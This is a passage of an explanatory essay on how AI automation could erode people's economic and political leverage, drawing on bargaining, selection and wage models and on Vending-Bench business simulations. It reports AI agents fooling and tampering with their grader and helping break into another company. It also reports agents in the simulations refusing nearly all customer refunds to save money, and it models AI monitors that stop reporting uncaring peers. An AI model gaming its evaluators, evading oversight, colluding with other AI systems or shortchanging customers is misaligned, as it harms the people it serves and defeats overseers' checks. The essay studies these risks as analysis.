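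Workers' savings also help pay for new machines. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) ask when automation stops depending on those savings. Suppose continued automation requires 20 units of investment a year, and the owners of machines and AI systems save 15. Workers must supply the other 5, so automation would slow down if wages fell too fast. Once the owners save 20, automation can continue without workers' savings.

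Governments also need workers. A government funded by income taxes collects more when its citizens are healthy and educated, so it recovers part of what it spends on schools and clinics. If it were funded by taxes on AI-run firms instead, it would recover none of that spending. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a scenario in which rich and powerful people no longer depend on workers and so lose their reason to support public education or a basic income. Carvalho presents this scenario as disastrous but unlikely.

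Voting seems to be the strongest protection because the right to vote doesn't depend on work. Retired people do little paid work, yet they receive a large part of public spending in most rich democracies, partly because they vote. But workers also have reason to support this spending, since their parents benefit from it and they expect to retire one day themselves. Kulveit and colleagues think voters could lose influence even while elections continue. Companies could spend their growing profits on lobbying, and politicians could come to rely on AI systems to draft and explain laws.

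As a last resort, people can turn to unrest. Strikes hurt a government only if the strikers' work matters. Mass protest works partly because soldiers and police may refuse to attack the crowd, and even a dictator has to keep these forces loyal. Automated surveillance and weapons would reduce the number of people whose cooperation a government needs to suppress a protest.

A government could replace lost wages with a monthly payment, as the imagined region does. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this leaves people more dependent on the state just as the state depends less on them. They describe a milder outcome in which people still live well but have little say in what the economy produces, and a worse one in which people can't afford necessities.

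### Wages when computers can do every job

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers, with robots where necessary, can do all valuable work, and computing power keeps growing. Some work is a *bottleneck*: the economy can't keep growing without more of it. Restrepo's examples include producing energy and feeding people. Computers eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. Other work, such as crafts or live performance, may stay entirely with people.

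Wages don't fall to zero in this economy, because a person who does a job frees up computing power for something else. Suppose the computing that replaces an hour of a surgeon's work costs $12. A hospital will pay a human surgeon up to $12 an hour but no more. In symbols, the long-run wage is at most

W = A × C,

where C is the amount of computing needed to replace an hour of the worker's most demanding task and A is the value of what one more unit of computing can produce. Both settle at fixed levels, so wages stop growing while output continues to rise with the number of computers. If output grows from 100 to 1,000 while total wages rise from 60 to 80, workers earn a third more, but their share of income falls from 60 percent to 8.

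Restrepo also finds that total wages would be at least as high as before. A cross-section of workers could move to a town without AI, produce what they used to, and earn their old wages, so a competitive economy must pay them at least that much as a group. Some workers could still lose a great deal. Automation comes gradually if computing is scarce, which gives workers time to move to other tasks, but some wages drop suddenly if computing is plentiful and each new program immediately takes over a job.

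The argument also assumes that labor and computing are the only scarce resources. A real town would also need land, water and power, and would have to outbid the AI-run firms for them. Suppose a family earns 100 and spends 30 on rent and 70 on everything else. If rent triples while everything else halves in price, the same purchases cost 125. A land tax could return the higher rent from landowners to the family, since nobody can avoid the tax by producing less land. Restrepo thinks the danger is limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of energy and usable land.

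### Labor's share of income and the price of power

Labor's share of US income fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019, according to *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026). A separate government series for nonfarm businesses fell to 53.8 percent in the third quarter of 2025, its lowest level since 1947. Most of this decline came before AI could do much office work, so AI can't be the main cause.

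Pay can rise even as labor's share of income falls. *Resolving the automation paradox* estimates that further automation would raise average wages, though it could also increase inequality and cut wages in some industries. Physical work may also slow the decline in labor's share. In a version of Restrepo's model in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), the share stays near half for a long time after computers take over mental work, because physical jobs are much harder to automate. It reaches zero by year 100, though the timing depends on the model's starting values.

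Data centers already compete with households for one necessity, electricity. PJM, which runs the power grid in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C., holds auctions that pay power plants to be available when needed. Its independent market monitor attributed about half the cost of the three auctions held between July 2024 and December 2025, or $23.1 billion, to existing and planned data centers. Customers pay for those auctions through their bills from June 2025 to May 2028.

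But data centers don't raise bills everywhere. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that states where electricity use had grown faster since 2019 tended to have smaller price increases. Much of a grid's cost is fixed, so new customers can lower everyone's share if the grid has spare capacity. When it doesn't, households compete with data centers for the same power, which pushes prices up.

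### Mohseni's bargaining model

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) works out when AI systems that don't care about people would still leave them as well off as they were before AI. In the model, all AI systems are one party and all people are another. They divide a fixed stock of resources, with people getting a share *x* and the AI getting the rest.

The AI's *independence*, θ (theta), is the fraction of its full productivity that it keeps without human help. At θ = 0 it can produce nothing alone, and at θ = 1 people add nothing. If full production is 1, the AI gets 1 − x when people cooperate and θ when it takes everything and works alone, so it gains from a deal only if x is less than 1 − θ.

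People need a share x_h to be as well off as before. They also need some minimum share, x̄, to keep supplying their labor and running the institutions the AI relies on. Exchange can leave both sides better off only if

θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h).

This condition depends on whether the AI still needs help. The AI's raw capability cancels out because it multiplies what the AI gets both with a deal and without one.

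In a numerical example, Mohseni measures people's welfare as 1 − e^(−sx), where x is their share of resources and s is how much they can get out of a given amount. Before AI, people had everything (x = 1) and s was 1, so their welfare was 0.63. If AI triples what people can get out of resources (s = 3), they reach the same welfare with a third of the resources. The example assumes that x̄ is only 5 percent, so it never matters here.

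| AI's independence (θ) | Productivity in human hands (s) | Most the AI would give up | Share people need | Can exchange keep people as well off as before? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 50% | 33% | Yes |
| 0.8 | 3 | 20% | 33% | No |
| 0.8 | 10 | 20% | 10% | Yes |
| 1 | any | 0% | more than 0% | No |

Even in the first row, people may not get their 33 percent. Suppose they would lose half their former welfare if talks failed, because the AI would take over land and energy they now use. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power could then offer them about 13 percent, and they would be better off accepting. In Mohseni's illustrative path, the AI's bargaining power grows with its independence, and exchange stops protecting people when θ is only about 0.34.

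People can also protect themselves if they are able to do damage. If θ is 0.8 and they could destroy output worth 20 percent of full production, the AI would give up as much as 40 percent to avoid a fight. If the AI became ten times as productive and people could still do only the same amount of damage, that damage would equal 2 percent of full production, and the AI would give up at most 22 percent.

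### Why being needed doesn't protect every supplier

Suppose AI-run firms can't operate without 1,000 people to repair power lines, but 10,000 people know how. The firms can hire whoever asks for the least, so each repairer has to accept little more than they would have without the job. In Mohseni's model, people gain from the AI's dependence on them only if it can't get the same help from someone else. The repairers could meet that condition by all joining one union. Chicken companies need growers too, but they can easily replace a single grower who asks for more.

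The owners of a scarce input are in a much better position. Mohseni computes an example in which 5 percent of people control something the AI needs, such as the chip supply. These owners stay better off than before AI, even without its goodwill, until θ passes 0.92. Everyone else already depends on the AI's goodwill at θ = 0.5. The gap comes from assuming that everyone else has less bargaining power and more to lose in a conflict, which seems plausible for people who own little.

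### Comparative advantage

The economics writer Noah Smith argues that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI did every job better. His Noahpinion post *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* gives an example in which a unit of computing produces $1,000 of value an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. Using the computing for medicine instead of engineering would lose $1,000 an hour, so the human doctor keeps the job. People have a *comparative advantage* in the work that requires them to give up the least other work.

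More plentiful computing can push down the human doctor's pay. She does a fifth as much as the AI doctor, so about a fifth of a unit of computing could replace her. At $2,000 a unit, replacing her costs $400, so her $200 job is safe. If new data centers bring the price down to $500, replacing her costs $100, and she can't charge more than that. Smith replies that a richer society would find ever more valuable uses for computing, which would keep its price up. Restrepo answers that an economy can't grow by adding engineering alone. If medicine is a bottleneck, it becomes more valuable until it is worth using computers for medicine too.

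Smith qualifies his headline by arguing that comparative advantage protects workers when something limits the amount of AI without limiting people, as a shortage of chips would. Energy and land don't qualify, because people need them too. If owners could always turn more energy into more computing, Smith writes, it could be profitable to starve people to run more AI. He thinks governments would prevent this and favors some legal limit on how much land and energy data centers can use.

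Mohseni accepts that comparative advantage can keep people useful, which means θ stays below 1. But to be as well off as before, people have to add more than the share they need. In the table's second row, they add 20 percent but need 33 percent.

### Property and law

Retired people live on savings and pensions without anybody needing their work. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that people could live alongside far more capable machines in the same way, provided everyone accepts a common system of law. Younger and stronger people don't rob pensioners, partly because the laws that protect pensioners' property also protect their own. AI-run firms would also have contracts and property to protect.

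This argument is serious, but it assumes that a society can't remove one group's rights without endangering everyone's. American governments, however, took land from Native nations, often in breach of treaties, while settlers' property stayed fairly secure. Carvalho considers the colonization of indigenous societies the closest precedent for his worst case.

Mohseni replies that laws bind a strong party only if it would lose more than it would gain by breaking them, and that this loss has to keep up with what AI can produce. People must either remain able to enforce the law themselves or depend on the aims of other AI systems that enforce it.

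People who expect to lose leverage may stop AI development while they still can, even if both sides could have gained from continuing. In the model, a promise that the AI could not break later would solve this problem. The best time to get that promise is while people can still refuse to continue, because they would have less bargaining power afterward.

### Cheap needs in a rich economy

If the region's million people need 20 billion a year and the region produces 50 billion, their needs take 40 percent of its output. If growth raises output to 2,000 billion, the same 20 billion is 1 percent, and a small tax would cover it.

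Mohseni agrees that growth makes people cheaper to satisfy, but points out that an AI that doesn't care about them still has no reason to pay. It would keep even the 1 percent if it had a use for it. If the payer cares at least a little, however, the low cost matters a lot.

In the model, *alignment* is the weight that the AI gives to people's welfare compared with its own goal, from 0 to 1. Suppose the AI no longer needs people and has all the bargaining power. The weight has to exceed

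κ / (κ + s/e),

where κ (kappa) is how much of its goal the AI achieves with each unit of resources and e is about 2.72. If κ is 1,000 and s is 10, the weight has to be above 0.996, so the AI must care about almost nothing but people. If κ and s grow together, 0.73 is enough however large they become. These numbers depend on how the model measures the two kinds of welfare, so only the pattern means much. Growth helps if it makes people better at using resources as fast as it makes AI better at using them, or if the AI's goal is one that it can finish.

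Human payers don't always cover small costs either. Rich countries gave about 0.33 percent of their national income in official foreign aid in 2024, less than half the 0.7 percent target that many had accepted decades earlier. They spend far more on their own pensioners, who can vote.

### Who owns the firms

If people owned the AI-run firms, profits could replace their wages. Critics of gradual disempowerment argue that human shareholders would notice if companies stopped serving them, and would replace the managers. These critics think a few owners are more likely to become extremely powerful than everyone is to lose control. The difference may not matter much to people without shares. In Mohseni's model, if AI remains an obedient tool, the other party is whoever controls it, and the outcome depends on how much that party cares about everyone else.

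The richest tenth of American households own close to nine-tenths of household-held stock. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, models how ownership affects what households can spend. In the model, automation lowers total household consumption when it displaces many low-skilled workers, makes retraining harder and wears out old equipment, and few households share in the profits. It raises consumption when productivity gains are larger, displacement is lower and ownership is broader. Bayraktar's rough comparison with current data puts the United States near the boundary between these outcomes.

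Broad ownership, perhaps through a public wealth fund, would help keep resources flowing to these people, but only as long as the owners can make firms pay dividends. Competition also puts pressure on dividends, since a firm that pays none can invest more. Similarly, in Mohseni's model, AI systems that give nothing to people spread unless penalties cancel their advantage.

### Working horses

The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from roughly 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. Horses could still pull a plow, so in a sense they kept their comparative advantage. But once farmers could buy tractors, that work no longer covered the cost of keeping the horses.

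Smith says that city land and people's time mattered more than feed, which was getting cheaper. On farms, though, feed took up land that had other uses. Around 1915, horses and mules ate the produce of about a quarter of American cropland, and a farmer who replaced them with a tractor could use the land that had fed them to grow something to sell. This is close to the exception Smith makes for energy. A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless* similarly argues that the resources that keep a worker alive might produce more if used for AI instead.

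The United States still has several million horses, kept mostly for riding, sport and company. Some people might likewise earn a living because others prefer a human musician or carer. But *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that no economic law guarantees enough of these jobs for everyone who wants one.

Horses show that markets don't support a population just because it was once useful. They are weaker evidence about people, because people have legal rights that somebody would first have to remove or get around.

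### Oil states

Governments that live on oil are a better test, because they govern people and need little tax from them. In 2001 Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those more dependent on oil tended to be less democratic. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo published a study that followed countries over much longer periods, and they found no general tendency for resource income to make countries less democratic. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Oil income therefore seems more likely to help rulers who already answer to few people than to destroy a working democracy.

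It also doesn't determine how well people live. Equatorial Guinea became one of Africa's richest countries per person after oil production took off in the 1990s, but in a 2006 survey about three-quarters of its people were poor. In Qatar, migrants do most of the work, but citizens get free health care, free schooling and well-paid government jobs, partly because the country has few citizens and a lot of gas.

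Fear of revolt is another reason governments provide for people whose work is not needed. As protests spread through the Arab world in 2011, Kuwait gave every citizen 1,000 dinars, about $3,500, and Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and benefits. Bahrain had less money and crushed its protests, with help from Saudi troops and a police force that included many foreign recruits. Its rulers did not have to rely entirely on their own citizens to suppress the protests, and automated security forces would give other governments the same advantage.

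Payments can also continue after people lose political power. Kuwait's emir dissolved the elected parliament in 2024 and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years, but citizens kept their subsidies and government jobs. This resembles the milder outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which people live well at the discretion of others.

The Gulf's migrants suggest that being needed isn't always enough to protect people. They make up more than nine-tenths of Qatar's workforce, and the country could not function without them. Yet for decades most could not change jobs without their employer's permission, and many had to borrow money to pay recruiters. Employers could easily replace each migrant with another from Nepal, India or Bangladesh, so the group's importance gave its members little leverage, as Mohseni's model would predict. In 2020, after years of foreign criticism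 ahead of the 2022 World Cup, Qatar dropped the permission rule and set a minimum wage of 1,000 riyals (about $275) a month.

Qatar's citizens had a recognized claim on the country's income, so they fared much better than the migrants who did most of the work. But oil states still need human workers, soldiers and officials, so their experience doesn't show whether such a claim would survive if nobody's work were needed.

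## Whether selection among AI systems would remove care for people

People who have lost their leverage depend on AI systems or their owners caring about them. Suppose some AI-run firms in the imagined region do care. They pay residents more than the tax requires and get nothing back, while their rivals spend the same money on data centers. *Selection* is the spread of firms or AI variants that keep and reinvest more, whatever anyone intended. It could shrink the caring firms' share of the economy even if no AI system turned against people.

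### Hendrycks's argument and the breeder's reply

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, set out this worry in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). His argument starts from three conditions for natural selection, which the philosopher Maarten Boudry (2025) explains in *The Selfish Machine*: individuals differ, they pass on their differences, and the differences affect how many descendants they leave. AI models also differ, each generation builds on the last, and those that do badly in the market fall out of use. Hendrycks expects companies and governments to adopt whichever agents help them beat their rivals. Such agents, he writes, will tend to be "deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints."

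Boudry agrees that AI development meets the three conditions, but he doubts that it will produce selfish systems. Dogs also met the conditions, and most became friendly because breeders chose which dogs had puppies. An animal is domesticated if people control its reproduction. AI systems are still domesticated by that test, since companies decide which models to train and release. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich make the full case.

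Boudry thinks competition between developers doesn't change this, because customers want safe products. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer. He concedes that superintelligent systems could become dangerous if they competed without anyone choosing between them. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he calls it strange that writers on AI risk neglect selection, a proven way to produce selfish creatures.

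Heylighen (2026) adds in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that language models take their goals from users and have no drive to survive or compete for resources. Even if that is right, selection can work without such a drive. Hybrid corn had none, but it spread across Iowa as farmers who planted it early made more money.

The comparison with breeding is a good reply to the fear that AI systems will turn on their users, but it is much less reassuring about dependents, because breeders choose for their own benefit. They bred dogs to be friendly to people, and they also bred broiler chickens that grow faster than their legs can bear. A company choosing an AI manager for its clinics would reject one that stole from the company, but it might prefer one that won contracts by employing fewer nurses. Airlines, one of Boudry's examples, lose business if they frighten passengers, because passengers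 are customers. His other example, nuclear power, is closer to the position of dependents, because people could influence it without being customers. He credits its safety mainly to public fear of radiation, which also brought strict regulation.

### Mohseni's invasion condition

Mohseni works out how strong the pressure against uncaring systems has to be. Caring AI variants give people a share x_a of their resources and keep 1 − x_a. Uncaring variants give nothing, but monitors catch them with probability q and take a fraction σ of what they have, so they keep 1 − σq on average.

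Each variant grows in proportion to what it keeps, so uncaring variants spread if

1 − σq > 1 − x_a, which simplifies to σq < x_a.

The expected penalty must be at least as large as the gift. A chicken firm makes the same comparison when it weighs the cost of floor space against the expected fine. Here the penalty need not come from a court, because Mohseni counts any loss, including customers leaving or a developer retiring the model.

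Suppose caring variants give away 5 percent of their resources, and monitors catch a fifth of uncaring variants and take half of those variants' resources. The expected penalty for an uncaring variant is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 percent of its resources. This is twice what a caring variant gives away, so uncaring variants die out.

The result changes if the monitors are AI systems from the same population and only the caring ones make reports. As uncaring variants spread, fewer monitors report, and the chance of catching an uncaring variant falls to 0.2 × (1 − *z*), where *z* is the uncaring share of the population.

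| Uncaring share of the population | Chance of catching one | Expected penalty | Uncaring variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 9% | shrink |
| 40% | 12% | 6% | shrink |
| 50% | 10% | 5% | hold steady |
| 60% | 8% | 4% | spread |

The tipping point is an uncaring share of 1 − x_a/(σq₀), where q₀ is the chance of detection when every monitor is honest. With these numbers, it is one half. A population that starts 60 percent uncaring would become entirely uncaring under the same rules and penalties that let a less uncaring population recover. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch.

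The more caring variants give away, the more easily uncaring variants can take over. If caring variants gave away 8 percent, the tipping point would fall to a population that is 20 percent uncaring, and at 10 percent these penalties would give no protection. If a gift of 1 percent covered people's needs, uncaring variants would have to exceed 90 percent of the population to take over. Growth that makes people cheap to support therefore helps caring firms survive, as long as somebody still penalizes uncaring ones.

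Mohseni also simulated a gradual change from AI that depends on people to AI that doesn't, in which AI variants cared about people to different degrees. When the mix of variants stayed fixed, people's average welfare fell below its pre-AI level 75 percent of the way through the change. With slow, medium and fast selection, it did so at 68, 49 and 29 percent. The exact figures depend on settings chosen for illustration, including an assumption that monitoring gets worse as AI becomes more capable.

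One very generous AI system would not solve the problem. If several systems care about people, each would rather another provided for them, since people benefit either way. In Mohseni's model, the most caring system gives away everything it has before the next most caring gives anything. The generous systems then stop growing and the others overtake them. If even one system with resources cares too little, people's share eventually falls until they are no better off than before AI.

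### Rewarding the systems that help

People could also keep caring systems in business by helping them in return. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) show how this could make care an advantage even when it costs more than it earns in a normal year.

In the model, AI systems belong to *lineages*, groups that share software and infrastructure, so one fault can bring down the whole group. In each cycle of training and deployment, a system either uses some of its resources to help people or keeps them all for making copies of itself. Occasionally a failure hits an entire lineage. People then repair some of the systems, preferring those that helped.

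A lineage of AI systems that never helps people grows fastest in normal cycles. But if it can't repair itself and people refuse to, the first failure wipes it out, however large it has become. Helping slows a lineage's growth slightly in every normal cycle but improves its chance of recovering from a failure. The lineage that grows fastest over the long run may therefore be one in which some systems help people and the others concentrate on copying themselves.

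If people offer repairs but no other reward, the best share of systems to have helping is

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)k/r.

Here *p* is the chance of a failure in each cycle, and *c* is the fraction of resources that helping uses. People repair a share *s* of the systems that helped and a share 1 − *s* of those that didn't, and *r* is the difference between the two shares. *k* is the lineage's ability to repair itself relative to people's ability to repair it. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second subtracts for repairs to systems that didn't help, and the third for self-repair. If the result is negative, no systems help.

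The table uses a 2 percent chance of failure and a 10 percent cost of helping.

| Helpers that people repair (s) | Self-repair relative to human repair (k) | Systems that help |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | 20% |
| 90% | none | 8% |
| 85% | none | 0% |
| 100% | one-tenth | 10% |
| 90% | one-twentieth | 2% |
| 100% | one-quarter | 0% |

The advantage disappears with fairly small changes, such as if people correctly reward helpers only 85 percent of the time, or if a lineage can repair itself a quarter as well as people can. These figures are only illustrations, because nobody has measured these quantities for real AI systems.

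If people repair helpers and non-helpers equally, selection never favors helping. This is true even if help makes people richer and better at repairing AI systems, because every lineage benefits from their skill, whether or not it helped. But if people also give helpers extra resources in normal cycles, and these at least replace what the helpers use to help, every system in the most successful lineage helps. This works like a price premium for better-kept chickens.

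### How the reward disappears

Lo and Zhao describe several ways this arrangement could break down. A lineage can use resources for self-repair instead of helping people. Once self-repair gives more protection for the same resources, the best lineage switches to it completely. The number of AI systems can also grow until people can offer little repair to each one, so that even modest self-repair is good enough.

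People may also stop checking which systems helped, because checking takes effort and those who don't check get most of the same benefits. In the model, this would take generations, as people who check have fewer children and gradually die out. In practice, people could stop much sooner because checking is a chore.

Even when selection favors some help for people, it may not favor enough. Lo and Zhao simulated an economy where people could survive a growing AI population only if at least 32 percent of the AI systems helped them. They ran it 1,000 times from the same starting point, varying only the timing of the AI systems' failures. In 52 percent of the runs, enough systems were helping within ten human generations for the human population to keep growing. In one example where people did well, the AI systems had five failures in the first human generation, compared with one in an example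 where people died out. The failures slowed the growth of the AI population and gave people time to become more useful to the AI systems.

Lo and Zhao also consider direct penalties, such as refusing to let a system copy itself. They find that a moderate penalty encourages systems to help, but when people judge behavior imperfectly, a very severe one can make it more worthwhile to appear helpful or to evade control. Mohseni's condition seems to imply that a harsher penalty is always better, because raising σ raises the expected loss, but in this case raising σ can also lower *q*.

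Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 OpenAI evaluation in which roughly 1,200 agents directed much of their activity at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 helped break into the computers of another company, Hugging Face.

### Machines that make machines

In Mohseni's invasion condition and Lo and Zhao's model, behavior is either helping or not helping. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, consider systems that can be very slightly worse than their neighbors.

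In the model, firms use machines that make both consumer goods and copies of themselves. People benefit most from a machine that makes exactly one copy, to replace itself, and uses the rest of its capacity to make goods. A software error then produces a machine that makes slightly more than one copy. Throughout, people own the firms and the electricity, and can unplug any machine.

If buyers can tell exactly how each machine behaves, the market can stop the spread of machines that make too many copies of themselves. Their price can fall to zero, so firms have no reason to supply them with the electricity they need.

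But suppose buyers can only estimate how many copies a machine made. Their errors follow a triangular distribution centered on zero and never exceed 0.1, so errors near that limit are rare. A normal machine, which makes one copy, can then get an estimate as high as 1.1, so buyers reject only machines with higher estimates. A machine that makes 1.1 copies is rejected half the time and leaves 0.55 accepted copies on average. A machine that makes 1.01 copies is rejected only 0.5 percent of the time and leaves about 1.005, so machines of this kind slowly replace the normal ones.

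Ely and Szentes prove that only perfect measurement would stop this, because any remaining uncertainty lets a small enough excess through. In the only stable outcome, machines make only more machines, people consume nothing, and the electricity people own has a price of zero.

That extreme result depends partly on the pattern of errors. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would reject the machine with 1.01 copies 5 percent of the time, so it would leave about 0.96 accepted copies and die out. Firms can also catch copying errors without understanding the software, by comparing each copy with the original. This would help much less if each AI system designed a different successor, because there would be no original to compare it with.

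The weakness that Ely and Szentes identify could still matter in Mohseni's model. An AI variant that gave people 4.9 percent instead of 5 would gain very little, but monitors would find it much harder to catch than a variant that gave nothing. The next variant could then give 4.8 percent.

### Invest now, give later

A caring firm might avoid the whole problem by postponing its generosity. Joe Carlsmith discussed this idea in a July 2025 talk on whether good values can compete. He thinks AI will eventually outcompete human labor in almost every job. Human values might still compete, because one party can do work that serves another's values. For example, parents can hire a security guard to protect their children without being good fighters themselves.

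The argument rests on the assumption, from Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), that a caring agent can copy whatever its rivals do to gain resources and act differently only when it spends them. Suppose two firms start with 100 each and earn 10 percent a year. If the caring firm gives away half its return every year, it has about 432 after 30 years, while its rival, which reinvests everything, has 1,745. If the caring firm also reinvests everything until then, it too has 1,745 and can give away far more.

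This plan does not work for people who need food in the meantime. Carlsmith lists the need to protect frail biological humans as a possible disadvantage for agents with good values. Farm animals have the same problem. A broiler lives for about six weeks, so if a company waits until it is richer to provide more floor space, the birds it has now will not benefit.

A caring firm could limit its competitive disadvantage by paying only for people's necessities at first. This would cost little if necessities took 1 percent of a region's output, but far more if they took 40 percent. Delaying further spending is therefore most practical once the economy is rich, and the danger that competition will eliminate caring firms is greatest before then.

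The firm would also have to keep its intentions for 30 years while it replaced its AI systems many times. Checking that each new system still cares about people takes time and money. A rival that doesn't mind what its new systems value can skip those checks.

### Rivals that gain from destruction

Copying a rival's strategy also fails if the strategy destroys what the caring agent wants to protect. Carlsmith contrasts an ordinary arms race with competition against "locust-like" agents, which value growth and consumption for their own sake. In an arms race, both sides might prefer to spend less on weapons, so they could gain from an enforceable agreement. A locust-like agent might burn a galaxy's resources to reach the next one 1 percent faster, and it has no reason to agree to stop because it doesn't want to save the resources for anything else.

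Being willing to risk disaster can also be an advantage. Wei Dai, a critic of the strategy-stealing assumption, gives an example in *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*. Two players take turns deciding whether to press a button. Whoever presses it has a 60 percent chance of winning and a 40 percent chance of making both players lose. If neither presses it, each has a 50 percent chance of winning.

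Both players value their own victory at 3 and a joint loss at 0. A values B's victory at 2, while B values A's at 0. B will press the button if it gets the chance, because 60 percent of 3 is better than half of 3. A moves first and has these options:

- Pressing the button is worth 0.6 × 3, or 1.8.
- Passing lets B press it, which is worth 0.6 × 2, or 1.2.
- Surrendering is worth 2.

A and B have the same button and the same odds, but A surrenders because it cares more about avoiding a disaster. A caring firm could face the same choice if its rival were willing to risk the water supply that both firms and all the residents used.

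Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require considerable limits on competition, at least to stop locust-like agents. This frightens him, because an authority strong enough to impose such limits could become oppressive or prevent useful change. One reader of the talk thought locust-like agents were less of a danger, putting the chance that defenders would have the advantage in space at about 80 percent and estimating that leaving such agents alone would lose about a fifth of the future's value.

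### Whether kept resources become growth

All these arguments assume that an agent can grow by using the extra resources it keeps. Mohseni states this assumption explicitly. In Lo and Zhao's model, resources go into making new AI systems, and in Ely and Szentes's model, machines produce new machines directly.

Selection works faster when firms can reinvest faster. Suppose uncaring firms own 1 percent of the economy and caring firms own the rest. Every firm earns 10 percent a year, and the caring firms give away 5 percent of their profits. Their assets grow by 9.5 percent a year, so the uncaring firms would need about 1,000 years to own half the economy. If care took two-thirds of profits, as it does for the chicken firm before prices fall, they would need about 74 years. If AI-run firms could earn 10 percent every week, uncaring firms would own half the economy in about 19 years, even if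 caring firms gave away only 5 percent of their profits.

Real firms don't always grow by keeping more of what they earn. Pig farmers often put their profits into larger farms, but in North Carolina, limits on new hog farms largely stopped them. Owners may take profits out of a firm and spend them. Investors may also give a caring firm money to expand, so it can grow without keeping much of its own. If the imagined region limited how many clinics each contractor could run, a contractor that employed fewer nurses would make more money but could not use it to take over other contractors' residents.

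## How AI agents behave when they run competing businesses

Models of selection assume that some AI systems will keep resources that others give away. Since 2025, researchers have been able to look for such differences directly by putting AI agents in charge of small businesses, mostly simulated, and recording how they treat customers, suppliers and rivals.

### The vending machine test

The best-known test comes from Andon Labs, the company behind the AI-managed shop in San Francisco. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) simulates a vending machine business to test whether an agent can do a simple job for a long time without losing track. At first the agents often couldn't. The better ones usually made a profit, but in some runs every model misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, and it rarely recovered afterwards.

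In the current version, described in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for one simulated year. It pays $2 a day for the machine's location, and the run ends if it misses the fee for more than ten days in a row. The agent finds suppliers online, haggles with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and unhappy customers write to ask for refunds. The prompt tells the agent to maximize profit and says it will be judged "solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year.

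In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email, trade with and pay one another, but each is scored on its own balance. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), customers there almost always buy the cheapest option, so an agent that charges more loses sales, much as the caring chicken firm does. TechFeed reports that in the July 2026 games the agents knew their rivals were AI systems but not which model ran which machine, because they used human pseudonyms. An agent could report a rival to management, but management only ever sent an automatic reply.

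A refund in this test is a small example of care that earns the agent nothing. The customer has already paid, other shoppers don't find out about the refund, and the agent loses money by treating the customer fairly.

### Solo scores and Arena scores

Several press reports mixed up the solo and competitive versions. For example, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gave $11,182 as the result for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in a contest against two rivals. Opus 5 averaged that amount when it ran a machine alone, and about $7,000 in the contest.

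| Arena games | Model | Average alone | Average in the Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about $7,400 |
| | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 |
| | Kimi K3 | – | about $3,200 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |
| | Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |

The September figures come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Each model whose average earnings are known both with and without rivals earned 12 to 37 percent less with rivals next to it. Price cuts probably explain only part of the drop, since the machines also shared one location's customers.

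### What the refunds cost

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that over the six July games, Opus 5 paid its customers $8.54 in refunds, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. In one game, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and computing, with no clear penalty.

That is about $109 a game for GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.42 for Opus 5. By refusing nearly everyone, Opus 5 saved about 1.5 percent of its final balance. If it had paid as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, it would have ended with roughly $6,900 instead of $7,000 and still come second, far ahead of Kimi K3.

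An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, put a higher value on the same habit. According to Claude World, its review of the year listed "refund avoidance" as a success and said this had saved hundreds of dollars. Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 when it ran alone, so even $400 would have been about 5 percent of that.

In the worked example, care cost the chicken firm twice its margin, so a firm that kept providing it after its competitors stopped would go out of business. Refunds posed no similar threat, and Opus 5 cut them without any competitive need to.

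The result does not show that paying refunds helps an agent win. First and second place were only about $400 apart, and averages in the solo test have margins of error of one or two thousand dollars, so chance could easily have reversed the order over six games. The two agents may also have received different numbers of complaints. The low cost of the refunds is better evidence than the ranking. Still, a saving of 1.5 percent could matter if firms reinvest what they keep for many rounds, and a vending machine business that lasts one year and cannot expand doesn't test that.

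### Lies to suppliers

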